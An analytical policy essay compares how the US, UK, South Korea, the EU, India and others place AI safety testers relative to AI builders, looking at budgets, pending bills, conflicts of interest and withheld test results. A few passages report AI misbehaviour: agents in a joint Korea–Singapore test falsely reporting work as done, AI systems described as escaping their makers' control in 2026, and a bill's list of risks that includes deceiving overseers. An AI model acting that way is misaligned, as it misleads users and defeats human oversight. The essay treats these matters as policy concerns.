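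Most of this debate is about power over companies, and a law that gave AISI such power would not make it independent of ministers. Under Kyle's code, for instance, companies would have had to hand over their test results, but the minister could still have decided what AISI did with them. AISI's place in government would matter more if it had more power. If Narayan had both a partnership with a developer and a testing body that could compel the developer to open its files, he could be tempted to use the testing body to get better terms in the partnership, or to hold it back to protect the partnership.

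Parliament could also protect AISI without requiring anything of companies, by giving its head a fixed term, showing its budget on a separate line and setting a date for its annual report. Such a law would cost little, and companies would have little reason to oppose it. ControlAI's plan for independent agencies would include similar protection, but it also includes powers over companies, which make it much harder to pass.

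## The United States: a small testing centre and a department that builds models

In the United States, the Department of Energy develops scientific AI models at its national laboratories, while the main civilian testers of frontier models work at the Department of Commerce's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). American builders and testers are therefore more separate than the British ones, who share a minister. But during 2026 the White House tightened its control over CAISSI, partly through an official who also has a leading role in the Energy Department's AI programme. Some members of Congress would go further and have the Energy Department do the testing.

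### The Genesis Mission and its models

President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission in November 2025. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, describes it as an effort to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, leads it. The mission had 297 projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Gil disputes reports that his office was diverting money from other research to Genesis.

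The department also builds its own models. FedScoop's *Energy Department wants to create science-specific AI models* reported in August 2026 that department scientists were developing one called Genesis-Science-1 with Arcee, an American AI company. Gil described it as "trained on the real work of the national laboratories". The model will be open-weight, so anyone can download, run and alter it. The department has invited other organisations to contribute base models, scientific data and help with fine-tuning, with new deadlines about every three months.

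Open weights make testing before release more important, because the department can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied. They also make a biased test easier to expose, since any competent laboratory can repeat it, but only after the model has been released. Genesis-Science-1 may be well behind the frontier in general ability, but a model that is good only at chemistry or biology can still be dangerous.

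At the Department of Energy, the team that makes the models also tests them. The department's April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*, describes a group drawn from all 17 national laboratories. The team supplies specialised scientific models, agents that run experiments, and versions of commercial frontier models adapted for the department. Under the heading "Evaluation and Assurance", the fact sheet also has the team measuring how much the models raise productivity and creating benchmarks for their "robustness, generalizability, scientific validity, and safety".

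On the scale of separation, this is a single team that both builds and tests models. Every developer has to test its own models, and the team plans to make its tools public, which will help outsiders check its work. But safety is the last item on a list that is mostly about whether a model is useful, and a team that has to show productivity gains has a reason to spend its time on the other items. The fact sheet mentions no tester outside the team.

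CAISSI could fill that gap, but it isn't clear that anyone has asked it to. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes the centre's purpose as working with industry on "commercial" systems. Its listed duties include assessing the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary" systems, which might cover a government model. Even then, the Energy Department would have to let CAISSI see the model before release, and the department's recent refusals to the nuclear safety board suggest it might not.

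### Nuclear weapons and the need for secret knowledge

There is also a strong case for having the Energy Department test models. Judging a model's advice on nuclear weapons requires classified knowledge, and most people who have it work for the department's laboratories or for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that looks after the weapons.

CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations. Its web page gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks it focuses on. The page does not mention nuclear weapons, but it lists the Energy Department among the agencies CAISI works with on evaluations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gave the energy secretary a leading role in building facilities to test AI and in assessing its uses. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the department's laboratories still have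 the knowledge to do this work.

Genesis may give the department's laboratories a stake in the results when they test private companies' models for nuclear risks. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the organisations that signed agreements with the department in December 2025. The Genesis team is building its agents on top of American companies' frontier models. If a laboratory found that one of those models revealed weapons secrets, Genesis might lose a tool it relied on.

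This is a fairly weak conflict of interest, because the department would suffer badly if secrets leaked and could switch to another company's model. Moving the nuclear tests of AI models to Commerce would also do more harm than good, because the new testers would know far less. A better arrangement would leave the laboratories to judge whether an answer is dangerous and have another body record any warning they give and what happens next.

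### Three names in three years

CAISSI began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Its early mission was simple. According to the GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024), it would create evaluation tools, test models and their safeguards, issue guidance on safety and do technical research. (GSA is the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government.)

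In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. By October 2026 it was called CAISSI, after the president's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

The centre's duties changed more than its initials did. CAISI still tests models for dangerous abilities, and it now looks for hidden back doors in foreign ones. But it must also serve as industry's main point of contact in government, guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, and help to ensure American "dominance" of international standards. In March, NIST (2026) presented five focus areas for the centre to an advisory committee: spreading AI through the American economy, helping American AI to win users abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. Of these, only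 supporting secure deployment comes close to testing American models for danger.

CAISI therefore has a dual mandate too, even though it builds no models. A report that an American model helps people make malware serves one duty but hinders the other, because foreign governments may cite the report when they restrict the model. A similar report on a Chinese model serves both duties.

CAISSI's parent agency, NIST, now develops AI as well. In August 2026 it signed an agreement with the Energy Department to contribute two projects to the Genesis Mission. One will develop AI agents for manufacturing and aims to multiply drone production tenfold in two years. The other will develop agents that defend power grids and other infrastructure against hackers. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, promoted the agreement and is now also CAISSI's acting director. He is responsible for the success of NIST's Genesis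 projects and would also be in charge of any test CAISSI ran on a Genesis model.

### Five agreements and about $15 million

CAISSI cannot require companies to hand over their models, so it relies on voluntary agreements, the first of which were with Anthropic and OpenAI. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISSI announced expanded agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. She argues that its tests may be rigorous but are not independent of industry, since the companies decide whether to take part. All five companies also have agreements with the Energy Department for Genesis, so the American government, like Britain's, is recruiting the same few companies both as partners in building AI and as subjects for testing.

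Congress provides CAISI with $10 million a year. The centre also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a government fund for upgrading computer systems, which it is spreading over two years at $5 million a year. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News leaves out the loan and gives the budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of Britain's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes the loan, counting about $15 million for 2026, and puts British funding at almost six times as much. Both comparisons put British funding at between about $80 million and $90 million.

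The smaller figure is a better indication of future funding because the loan will run out. The loan is presumably the $10 million that GSA announced in July 2024, which a member of Congress called a "one-time grant" when FedScoop reported it. Congress also gave the institute up to $10 million that year to get started, so its regular funding has not grown since. If CAISI spent its regular funding only on companies with agreements, it would have had $5 million for each when there were two, and would have $2 million for each now that there are five.

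Even the $10 million is a ceiling, so NIST could spend less on testing. The statement that accompanied the 2026 budget, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research but only "up to" $10 million for the centre.

### A director for four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, to run the centre. The White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His past job could reasonably raise concerns about his judging Anthropic's models, but it was publicly known when the department hired him, and a rule against his testing those models would have dealt with the problem. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since.

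In the same month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to manage the centre with him, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Kratsios directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Cairncross is the national cyber director.

The centre then became less visible. In May the Commerce Department removed the details of the Google, Microsoft and xAI agreements from its website without explanation. The president's June order on testing models before release gave the centre no role, and a Commerce spokesperson declined to tell Axios' *AI+ Government* why. Officials finished a framework for these tests in August, but CBS News found that they still had not published it in September, so outsiders could not check what part the centre had in it.

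Also in June, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its reports on models. The centre's page still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, so the halt may have come late in the month or there may have been an exception. One would expect an agency that also promotes American models to keep reporting on Chinese ones, but a single report is not enough to show that the halt exempted them. Members of Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped, but by November ABC News had found no public explanation.

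The centre continued its other work after the halt. Two people familiar with that work told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models. Its head of AI safety at the time was Paul Christiano, a leading researcher who used to work at OpenAI. By early December NIST was asking for comments on the centre's draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model helps someone do a task they could not otherwise do. The centre had also issued advice on preparing for accidents during training and testing. It can therefore still publish guidance on how to test models, but the results of its own tests are not public.

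In October Reuters, citing the technology news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there.

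### Closer to the president

The worrying interpretation is that the White House wants to control what the testers find, or at least what anyone hears about it. It had already removed one director and stopped CAISI from publishing its reports on models. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make these decisions. No one has produced an example of the White House changing a finding, but without published reports, outsiders would have little chance of noticing if it did.

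The other interpretation is that CAISSI's staff were being ignored and will now have more influence, and perhaps more money. There is good evidence that they were being ignored. In 2026 the administration put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. The centre seems to have tested a model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Yet Transformer concludes that the tests had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle between people close to the president. The White House official who explained the October plan gave a similar reason for it, saying that poor coordination with Commerce had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions.

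Britain's example shows that a testing body can work closely with political leaders and still publish unwelcome results. The AI Security Institute did so while its chief technology officer advised the prime minister, but it also kept its own directors and staff, and its budget grew. CAISI, by contrast, would be moving its senior people to the White House when it has no permanent head and its reports on models have stopped.

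The choice of Kratsios matters more than closeness to the president. NIST says his office leads the Genesis Mission across the government, while Zhang says the Energy Department leads it. Kratsios probably coordinates the department's scientists more than he commands them. But he helped launch the programme's partnerships with companies and has an obvious interest in its success. Before 2026, a dispute between the Energy Department's builders and the Commerce Department's testers would have had to go to the president's staff, and perhaps to the president. If the three officials answer to Kratsios, he could settle such a dispute himself.

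An informal arrangement makes this harder to see, because it appears on no organisation chart and a congressional committee has no document to request. CAISSI would be better off if the White House wrote the arrangement down and let the centre publish again. If reports on American models reappear after the move, the optimists will have a much stronger case.

A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, now sits above Kratsios's office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in October that its heads would be the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. According to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), it has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It too has a dual mandate, as AFP's headline suggests.

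### Two bills that would put testing in the Energy Department

Senators have twice proposed making the Energy Department the government's main tester of advanced AI. The first proposal would also have made the department a much bigger builder of AI. AGORA, a database of AI laws, dates that bill to 10 July 2024 and now lists it as defunct (*Department of Energy AI Act*, 2024).

The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years. It would have required the energy secretary to develop "best-in-class" foundation models for science and national security, set up at least eight AI research centres in the national laboratories, and hire and train at least 500 new researchers. The same effort would have included a programme to evaluate and reduce AI's risks. That programme would have begun with a list of dangerous abilities an AI system might have,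 including helping with nuclear weapons information, writing malware, deceiving the people in charge of it and acting on its own against their intentions.

That list was good for its time, but the bill's funding would probably have favoured building models over testing them. It guaranteed each research centre at least $30 million a year, or $240 million for eight, and reserved a tenth of the total, another $240 million, for education and training. It set no minimum for evaluating risks, so the testers would have had to compete with the model builders for the remaining $1.9 billion or so. The secretary would have decided between them, and Congress could most easily have judged his success by the models. It's hard to find a closer modern equivalent of the Atomic Energy Commission than a department doing both jobs under one secretary. He would have had to consult the Commerce Department, the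 intelligence agencies and others on risks, but none of them could have overruled him.

The second proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), deals only with testing and would give the testers far more power than CAISSI has. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it as S. 2938 on 29 September 2025.

The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by resolution. The secretary would have to set up an evaluation programme within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over whatever the programme needed, which could include code, training data and weights. Nobody could release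 a covered system without meeting these duties. The penalty for breaking the rules would be at least $1 million a day.

A company that cooperated could release its model however bad the results, because the bill only penalises refusing to be tested. The developer would get a formal report, and Congress would get recommendations for permanent oversight within 360 days and updates every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

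Some of the bill's provisions would protect the testers' independence. It calls for classified tests by independent third parties and for blind evaluations, but only "to the extent feasible", and the department would decide what was feasible. Congress must approve any change to the threshold, so a secretary could not quietly raise it to exempt a favoured model.

Hawley and Blumenthal wrote the bill two months before the president launched Genesis, when the Energy Department's interest in building AI was easier to overlook. The bill would now put the testers under the secretary whose department is making Genesis-Science-1. It might not cover that model, because a specialised model could fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and because the duties apply to a "person" who develops a system. American courts normally presume that "person" does not include the federal government. Arcee could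 still count as a developer, but the duties might not apply to a model that the laboratories trained alone.

The programme would also have to propose ways for the government to prevent or manage superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". If the government took over a company's models, the department would be an obvious place to put them, because it has 17 laboratories and some of the world's biggest computers, so its testers would be advising Congress on whether their own department should grow.

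### Strengthening CAISSI where it is

Other bills would leave testing in the Commerce Department and give the centre the legal basis it lacks. The most ambitious is the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would authorise $100 million for the centre, which Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance website, says is a yearly figure for 2027 to 2029. That would be a little more than Britain spends. The draft would move the centre out of NIST but keep it within the department. The centre would also license private auditors, and frontier developers would have to hire one but would not have to follow its advice.

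Moving the centre out of NIST would separate it from an agency whose mission, according to the House Science Committee (2026), is to promote American innovation and industry. But the centre would still be in the Commerce Department, whose own mission is to create the conditions for economic growth. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have therefore discussed moving it to the Energy Department, the State Department or the Pentagon. The Energy Department has the secrets and the supercomputers, but the move would transfer the testers from a department that promotes AI companies to one that is in partnership with the same companies and also builds models.

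The draft also contains a provision to override state laws on AI, which most Democrats found too broad. By July 2026 its drafters had not introduced it and were trying to pass parts of it separately, including through the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee debated and amended in late June. That bill would write the centre's existing duties into law and order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Supporters wanted to add closer to $100 million, but a House rule capped the amount at $20 million. Even so, the bill would double the centre's regular funding and prevent a president from abolishing the centre without Congress.

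The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) also contain sections on the centre. None of these proposals had become law by early December, and any bill Congress has not passed when its two-year term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

| Proposal | Where the testers would be | Status |
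|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy AI Act | Energy Department, inside its programme to build AI | Defunct |
| S. 2938 | Energy Department | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025; not passed |
| Great American AI Act | Commerce Department, outside NIST | A draft, not introduced by July 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | NIST, with a study of moving them | In the House Science Committee in June 2026; not passed |

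A legal basis would help less than its supporters hope. It would not have protected Burns unless the law also limited the president's power to dismiss the director. The law set out the duties of the Pentagon's testing office and required it to have adequate staff, but the office still lost most of its people. A clause requiring CAISSI to publish its reports by a fixed date might help it more than the extra $10 million, and would cost almost nothing.

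### Auditors by 31 December

While Congress debated who in government should test AI, the administration signed an accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX in September 2026. On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying it out. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

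According to the White House, the controls are supposed to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The problem is real, since several AI systems got out of their makers' control in 2026. But the commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

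An outside auditor can make people somewhat less dependent on a company's account of itself. A good one would see internal systems and records that CAISI, with its small staff and voluntary agreements, may never see. But an auditor who works for one company cannot easily compare its models with a rival's, and few private firms will have enough classified knowledge to judge a model's advice on nuclear weapons. Each company will also choose its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be agreeable. The FINRA-style standards body would at least spread that problem across the whole industry.

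The deadlines also don't cover the government's own models. Neither the Energy Department nor Arcee is among the six signatories, so nobody has to hire an auditor for Genesis-Science-1. The department could hire one anyway before it releases the weights, or ask CAISI to test the model and publish the results.

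## Governments that place both jobs under one roof

South Korea, India and the European Union separate AI testing from AI development less than the United States does. In each, the organisation that tests models also builds AI, funds it or promotes it. Nobody seems to have documented a biased safety test in any of the three, but so few results are public that one could easily have gone unnoticed.

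### A safety institute inside a research institute

President Yoon Suk-yeol announced in May 2024 that South Korea would open an AI safety institute. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*, an official in his office said it would be a national research institution because AI was developing so fast. The official also presented AI safety as part of a plan to make Korea one of the world's top three AI countries, but did not argue that testers should work beside builders. The government had not yet decided where to put the institute.

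The institute opened that November as part of ETRI, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state body under the Ministry of Science and ICT. ETRI lists it among its units, along with two AI research laboratories. With support from the ministry, ETRI has also released six vision-language models, which work with pictures as well as text, and a set of tests for the safety of such models. Research teams often supply both the models and the tests, and this does little harm when anyone can download the models and test them again. The institute would be in a harder position if ETRI built a model for hospitals, because the head of ETRI would then be in charge of both the engineers and the people testing their work.

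The science ministry announced the institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security. His three-year term runs until 11 November 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director*. He has kept the post under a new president. A fixed term gives him some protection against a minister who dislikes his findings, but not control of his budget or staff.

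The AI Basic Act has also given the institute a legal basis since January 2026. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the Act called for the science minister to establish, designate or operate a safety institute. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists the law's purposes as protecting human rights and dignity, improving the quality of life and strengthening national competitiveness. In the version listed by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026), Article 12 covers the safety institute, and the next chapter covers support for the AI industry.

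This combination also has critics on the industry's side. In *통합적 접근의 명암*, a paper for the American think tank ITIF, 김 and 오마르 (2025) describe the Act as the world's first to combine AI strategy, promotion and regulation. They admire the promotional parts but fear that badly aimed rules will undermine them. People who want to separate the jobs usually worry that promotion will weaken safety, but a government could also separate them to keep its industrial policy free of safety rules.

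### Six people to test and advise

The Korean institute would have a dual mandate even if it left ETRI. It looks for serious dangers, including models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons (Korea AISI, *AI Safety Assessment*). But it has also committed to helping Korean AI companies become more competitive and expand abroad (Korea AISI, *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI*). It does this partly by consulting on safety, one of its listed tasks (Korea AISI, *Vision & Mission*).

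Consulting is useful to a start-up that has never tested a model for biological risks. But the workshop run by Jackson and colleagues warned auditors not to sell or give this kind of service to developers they will later audit. Korea AISI could reduce the problem by having different people advise companies and test their models. Its *Organization* chart shows three main sections, for policy, evaluation and research, but not which of them advises companies.

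The institute may be too small for such a division. Its evaluation office has seven people, one of whom deals with law and standards, according to data that the legislator Lee Jeong-heon obtained from the ministry and the institute. That leaves six to test models, as the ZDNet Korea article *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026) reports. The testers have five servers with AI chips, two of them rented from a private cloud company. Lee's office thinks this is too little to test the largest models thoroughly.

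The institute's budget for 2026 is 8.9 billion won, or about $6 million. Britain spends nearly fourteen times as much on its institute, according to the same data.

Lee belongs to the Democratic Party and sits on the parliamentary committee that oversees the science ministry. He argues that being part of ETRI limits the institute's independence and its ability to hire experts. He wants parliament to amend the AI Basic Act so that the institute controls its own budget and appointments.

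His point about hiring is unexpected, because the usual argument for keeping testers near builders is that it gives them more expertise. ETRI has AI laboratories, but its safety institute has only six testers, so being close to builders evidently doesn't guarantee enough skilled testers. However, a separate institute with the same six people and five servers would not test much better. Lee's amendment would help most if parliament also gave the institute more money.

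### The ministry's own models

The science ministry also runs Korea's project to build national AI models, which it launched in June 2025 with five teams. The project aims to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). By September 2026 the government was reviewing whether to hold the final round, though the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the project would continue.

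An even bigger programme is due to start in March 2027. The government plans to spend 4.7 trillion won (more than $3 billion) on frontier AI, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). That is over 500 times the safety institute's 2026 budget. Even if the programme lasts five years, it would cost about 100 times that budget each year.

The ministry chooses which teams stay in the national project. In the second round, in August 2026, it awarded up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' judgments and 25 for users' ratings, according to *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* (서, 2026). None of these categories was specifically for safety, though the experts may have considered it. Of the benchmark points, 25 came from an index by Artificial Analysis, a private company that ranks models from many countries. The start-up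 Motif Technologies scored highest on it with 47, ahead of Upstage (37), SK Telecom (35) and LG AI Research (31).

Five days after these scores were reported, the ministry eliminated Motif and kept the other three teams (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The ministry did not publish the teams' rankings at first. After critics questioned how open the process had been, it named the top team in each category, with SK Telecom and LG each leading two (김, 2026, *독자 AI 프로젝트 평가 투명성 논란에 과기정통부 항목별 1위 공개*).

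Motif may have deserved to lose, because the index counted for only a quarter of the total. But critics had grounds to ask for an explanation because an outside company had published its own scores for all four models, and the ministry gave a partial one within two days. Hiring an outside judge did the ministry no harm beyond some embarrassment.

The public has had to rely much more on the builders for evidence of safety. LG AI Research gave its model K-EXAONE 2.0 an average of 94.6 on two safety benchmarks, compared with 89.0 for the best of three Chinese models. One of those benchmarks partly measures compliance with Korean standards, which probably favours a Korean model. The score may well be accurate, but LG calculated it while competing for further state support.

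### Forty-two tests and one named result

From January 2025 to April 2026, the Korean institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models. In May 2026 it published the models' names and the kinds of test, but no scores. 이 (2026), in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*, reports that people in the industry thought the institute withheld the scores because it was reluctant to reveal how far Korean models, including those from the ministry's project, lagged behind the big American companies' models.

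This is the closest thing to a documented conflict of interest in South Korea, but it is weak evidence because it is speculation by unnamed people. An institute might keep scores secret for better reasons, such as promises to developers. The speculation is also only about whether the institute published results, and nobody has suggested that it changed any. Still, the suspicion is reasonable, because a low score would embarrass the ministry that chose and funded the model, and the institute belongs to that ministry's research system.

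By August 2026 the institute had published results for only one named commercial model, Kakao's Kanana. Kakao is not one of the three teams left in the national project. The ministry announced in December 2025 that Kanana had scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both foreign models were about a year and a half old at the time, so the result is weak evidence of how Kanana compares with current models. The institute may have chosen them because they were similar in size or easy to obtain, but the comparison still makes a Korean company look good.

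The ministry confirmed to mt.co.kr that none of the 42 tests took place before the model's release (*Can't verify safety before launch?*, 2026). South Korea has no legal procedure for developers to hand over unreleased models. This gap seems strange for the national project, because the ministry could make early access a condition of its support without a new law.

The ministry defended its record by pointing out that governments rarely publish tests of commercial models. It counted only two joint publications by Britain and the United States, and none by Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France or Australia. That count seems too low for Britain, since the same article describes a British report on an OpenAI model's performance in a simulated cyberattack. But the general point is fair, because South Korea has published little and several other governments even less.

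The institute has since become more open. In June 2026 it released detailed results from a joint test with Singapore of whether AI agents leak private data while doing ordinary office tasks. Agents that did the tasks well did not always handle the data carefully, and some reported finishing work they had not done. The report identified the models only as A, B and C. Kim, the director, promised to publish as much as possible in future unless the developer objected, though some models might stay anonymous at companies' request.

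Private companies may cooperate only if they have a right to object, but there is no good reason to give the same right to a team building a national model with public money. The ministry could require each team to accept publication of its test results under the model's name, with only dangerous details removed. The director would then not have to decide whether to upset the ministry by publishing a bad score.

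### Judging other countries' models

Kim also sees a larger role for his institute. If China and the United States could not inspect each other's AI systems, a third country or an international organisation might do it, and South Korea would like to be that country (김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*).

South Korea has some advantages for this job. Its safety institute has partners among the large American companies, and the country is not one of the two leaders in AI. But it would be judging its rivals' products while spending 4.7 trillion won to catch up with them. If its testers found a dangerous flaw in a Chinese model, officials in Beijing could suspect them of helping SK Telecom or LG. Publishing equally frank reports on Korean models would best answer that suspicion. An independent budget would also help, because Kim's institute could then plausibly refuse a request from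 the ministry.

### The European Union's AI Office

The EU's AI Office has more power and a wider mix of duties than the Korean institute. According to Araujo and colleagues, it has an AI safety unit and started with €46.5 million in funding. It belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which appoints its head and funds it from the EU budget. Other units of the Office support research and innovation, so on the scale of separation, its testing and promoting sides count as two units of one body.

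The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the Commission the exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model through an API or its source code, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Most AI safety institutes lack comparable powers, and a tester that can order a model's withdrawal has less need to stay on good terms with the developer.

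The Act also covers public developers, such as government laboratories, because its definition of a provider includes a "public authority, agency or other body" that develops a model. It is much less clear whether the American bill would cover them, because it would impose testing duties on a "person".

The EU funds models too. The best-known example is OpenEuroLLM, a group of universities, companies and computing centres that began work in 2025 on open language models for European languages. More than half of its budget of about €37 million comes from the EU. That budget is small compared with the cost of a frontier model, so the Commission's financial stake in any one model is still modest. The Commission has a larger political stake because European leaders have made technological sovereignty a main aim of their AI policy.

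A Commission with a favourite model would find it easiest to be lenient when deciding which duties apply. The Act's strictest duties are for the systemic-risk class, which normally starts at 10²⁵ operations. Engineers estimate a model's total by multiplying six by its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and by the pieces of text it trains on. For a model with 30 billion parameters and 4 trillion pieces of text, the result is:

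6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³

This is about a fourteenth of the threshold, so a European model of that size would normally avoid the strictest duties. The Commission can still put a smaller model in the class if the model's abilities justify it. But it would have to decide whether a model it had helped fund deserved closer scrutiny, and no one would notice if it did nothing.

The Act contains two partial remedies. A scientific panel of experts independent of AI developers can formally warn the AI Office about a model, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate one. These are good checks because they bring in people who don't depend on the success of a European model. But the Commission selects the panel and decides whether to act on its warnings. The checks would be stronger if the Commission had to publish each warning and its response, after a short period for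 removing secrets.

The Korean ministry's count suggests that the Office had published no evaluation of a named commercial model by August 2026. There is also no known test by the Office of OpenEuroLLM's models. This may be because the Office's powers are so new, and there is no evidence that it has protected a European developer.

### India's mission

India combines the two jobs more openly. Its AI safety institute, which the government announced in January 2025, is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the electronics and information technology ministry. The mission also supports the development of national models. In April 2025 the government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build one and gave it access to subsidised AI chips.

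The mission's original budget, from March 2024, set aside about 19.7 billion rupees for an innovation centre to develop models, nearly a hundred times the roughly 0.2 billion for "safe and trusted AI". Developing models costs far more than testing them, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The government planned this budget before it announced the institute.

The institute works through universities and other partners and has no large central laboratory. This could protect it to some extent, because a professor paid by her university can criticise a national model without risking her job. But she may still depend on the mission for grants and computing time. Araujo and colleagues note that when Indian officials were considering a safety institute in 2024, local discussion centred on what AI could do for health, education and agriculture. They thought institutes combining safety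 with innovation might appeal more to developing countries.

That is a sensible reason for a poor country to want one programme, since a safety institute that ignored the benefits of AI might get little money or attention. It is a weaker reason for letting that programme judge the models it pays for. No published safety test of a national model by the Indian institute has come to light, so outsiders have nothing to check. The mission could fund the institute's partners several years in advance and let them publish without its approval. These changes would require little of the mission.

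### Japan, France, Singapore and China

According to Lee Jeong-heon's data, Japan's institute has 31 staff and plans to have 60 by the end of 2026 and eventually about 200. Its secretariat sits in an agency under the economy and industry ministry, which also subsidises Japanese companies that develop foundation models. The testers and the officials who subsidise developers therefore work in different bodies but answer to the same minister. Japan AISI's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), published in March 2026, groups the institute's main activities under evaluation methods and guides, standards, international cooperation, and work with industry and society. This emphasis gives the ministry fewer chances to interfere, because a guide to testing does not embarrass anyone, but it also leaves the public with little information about particular models.

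France's institute, INESIA, which started in early 2025, is instead a network of existing public bodies. Its members include the national cybersecurity agency and Inria, a computer science institute that both studies and develops AI. An office under the prime minister and a directorate of the economy ministry jointly steer the network. This arrangement saves money and lets the government use experts where they already work, but it also makes it harder to say who is responsible for a weak test, especially if members disagree. According to Araujo and colleagues, France has put more weight on innovation than the first three institutes did. Its public investment bank also holds shares in Mistral, the country's leading AI developer, so the economy ministry would have an interest in the result if INESIA tested a Mistral model.

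Singapore gave the role of safety institute to its existing Digital Trust Centre, which had received about $37 million in 2022. The centre belongs to one university, while another hosts the national programme that develops SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages. The testers and builders thus have different employers. But the government agency that promotes Singapore's digital industry supports both, so they compete for the support of the same officials. Singapore has the practical advantage of testing models jointly with other countries. If Korean researchers run the same tests on a SEA-LION model, Singapore's officials cannot easily hide a bad result.

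China's arrangements are the least clear. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues found that the Chinese AI Safety Network had few links to the government and showed little public sign of activity. The newer China AI Safety and Development Association has members that train models, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also grades frontier models for risk. Other members could challenge a laboratory that graded its own model too leniently, but they might hesitate because they all train models and would expect to be challenged in return.

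### Would anyone have noticed a biased test?

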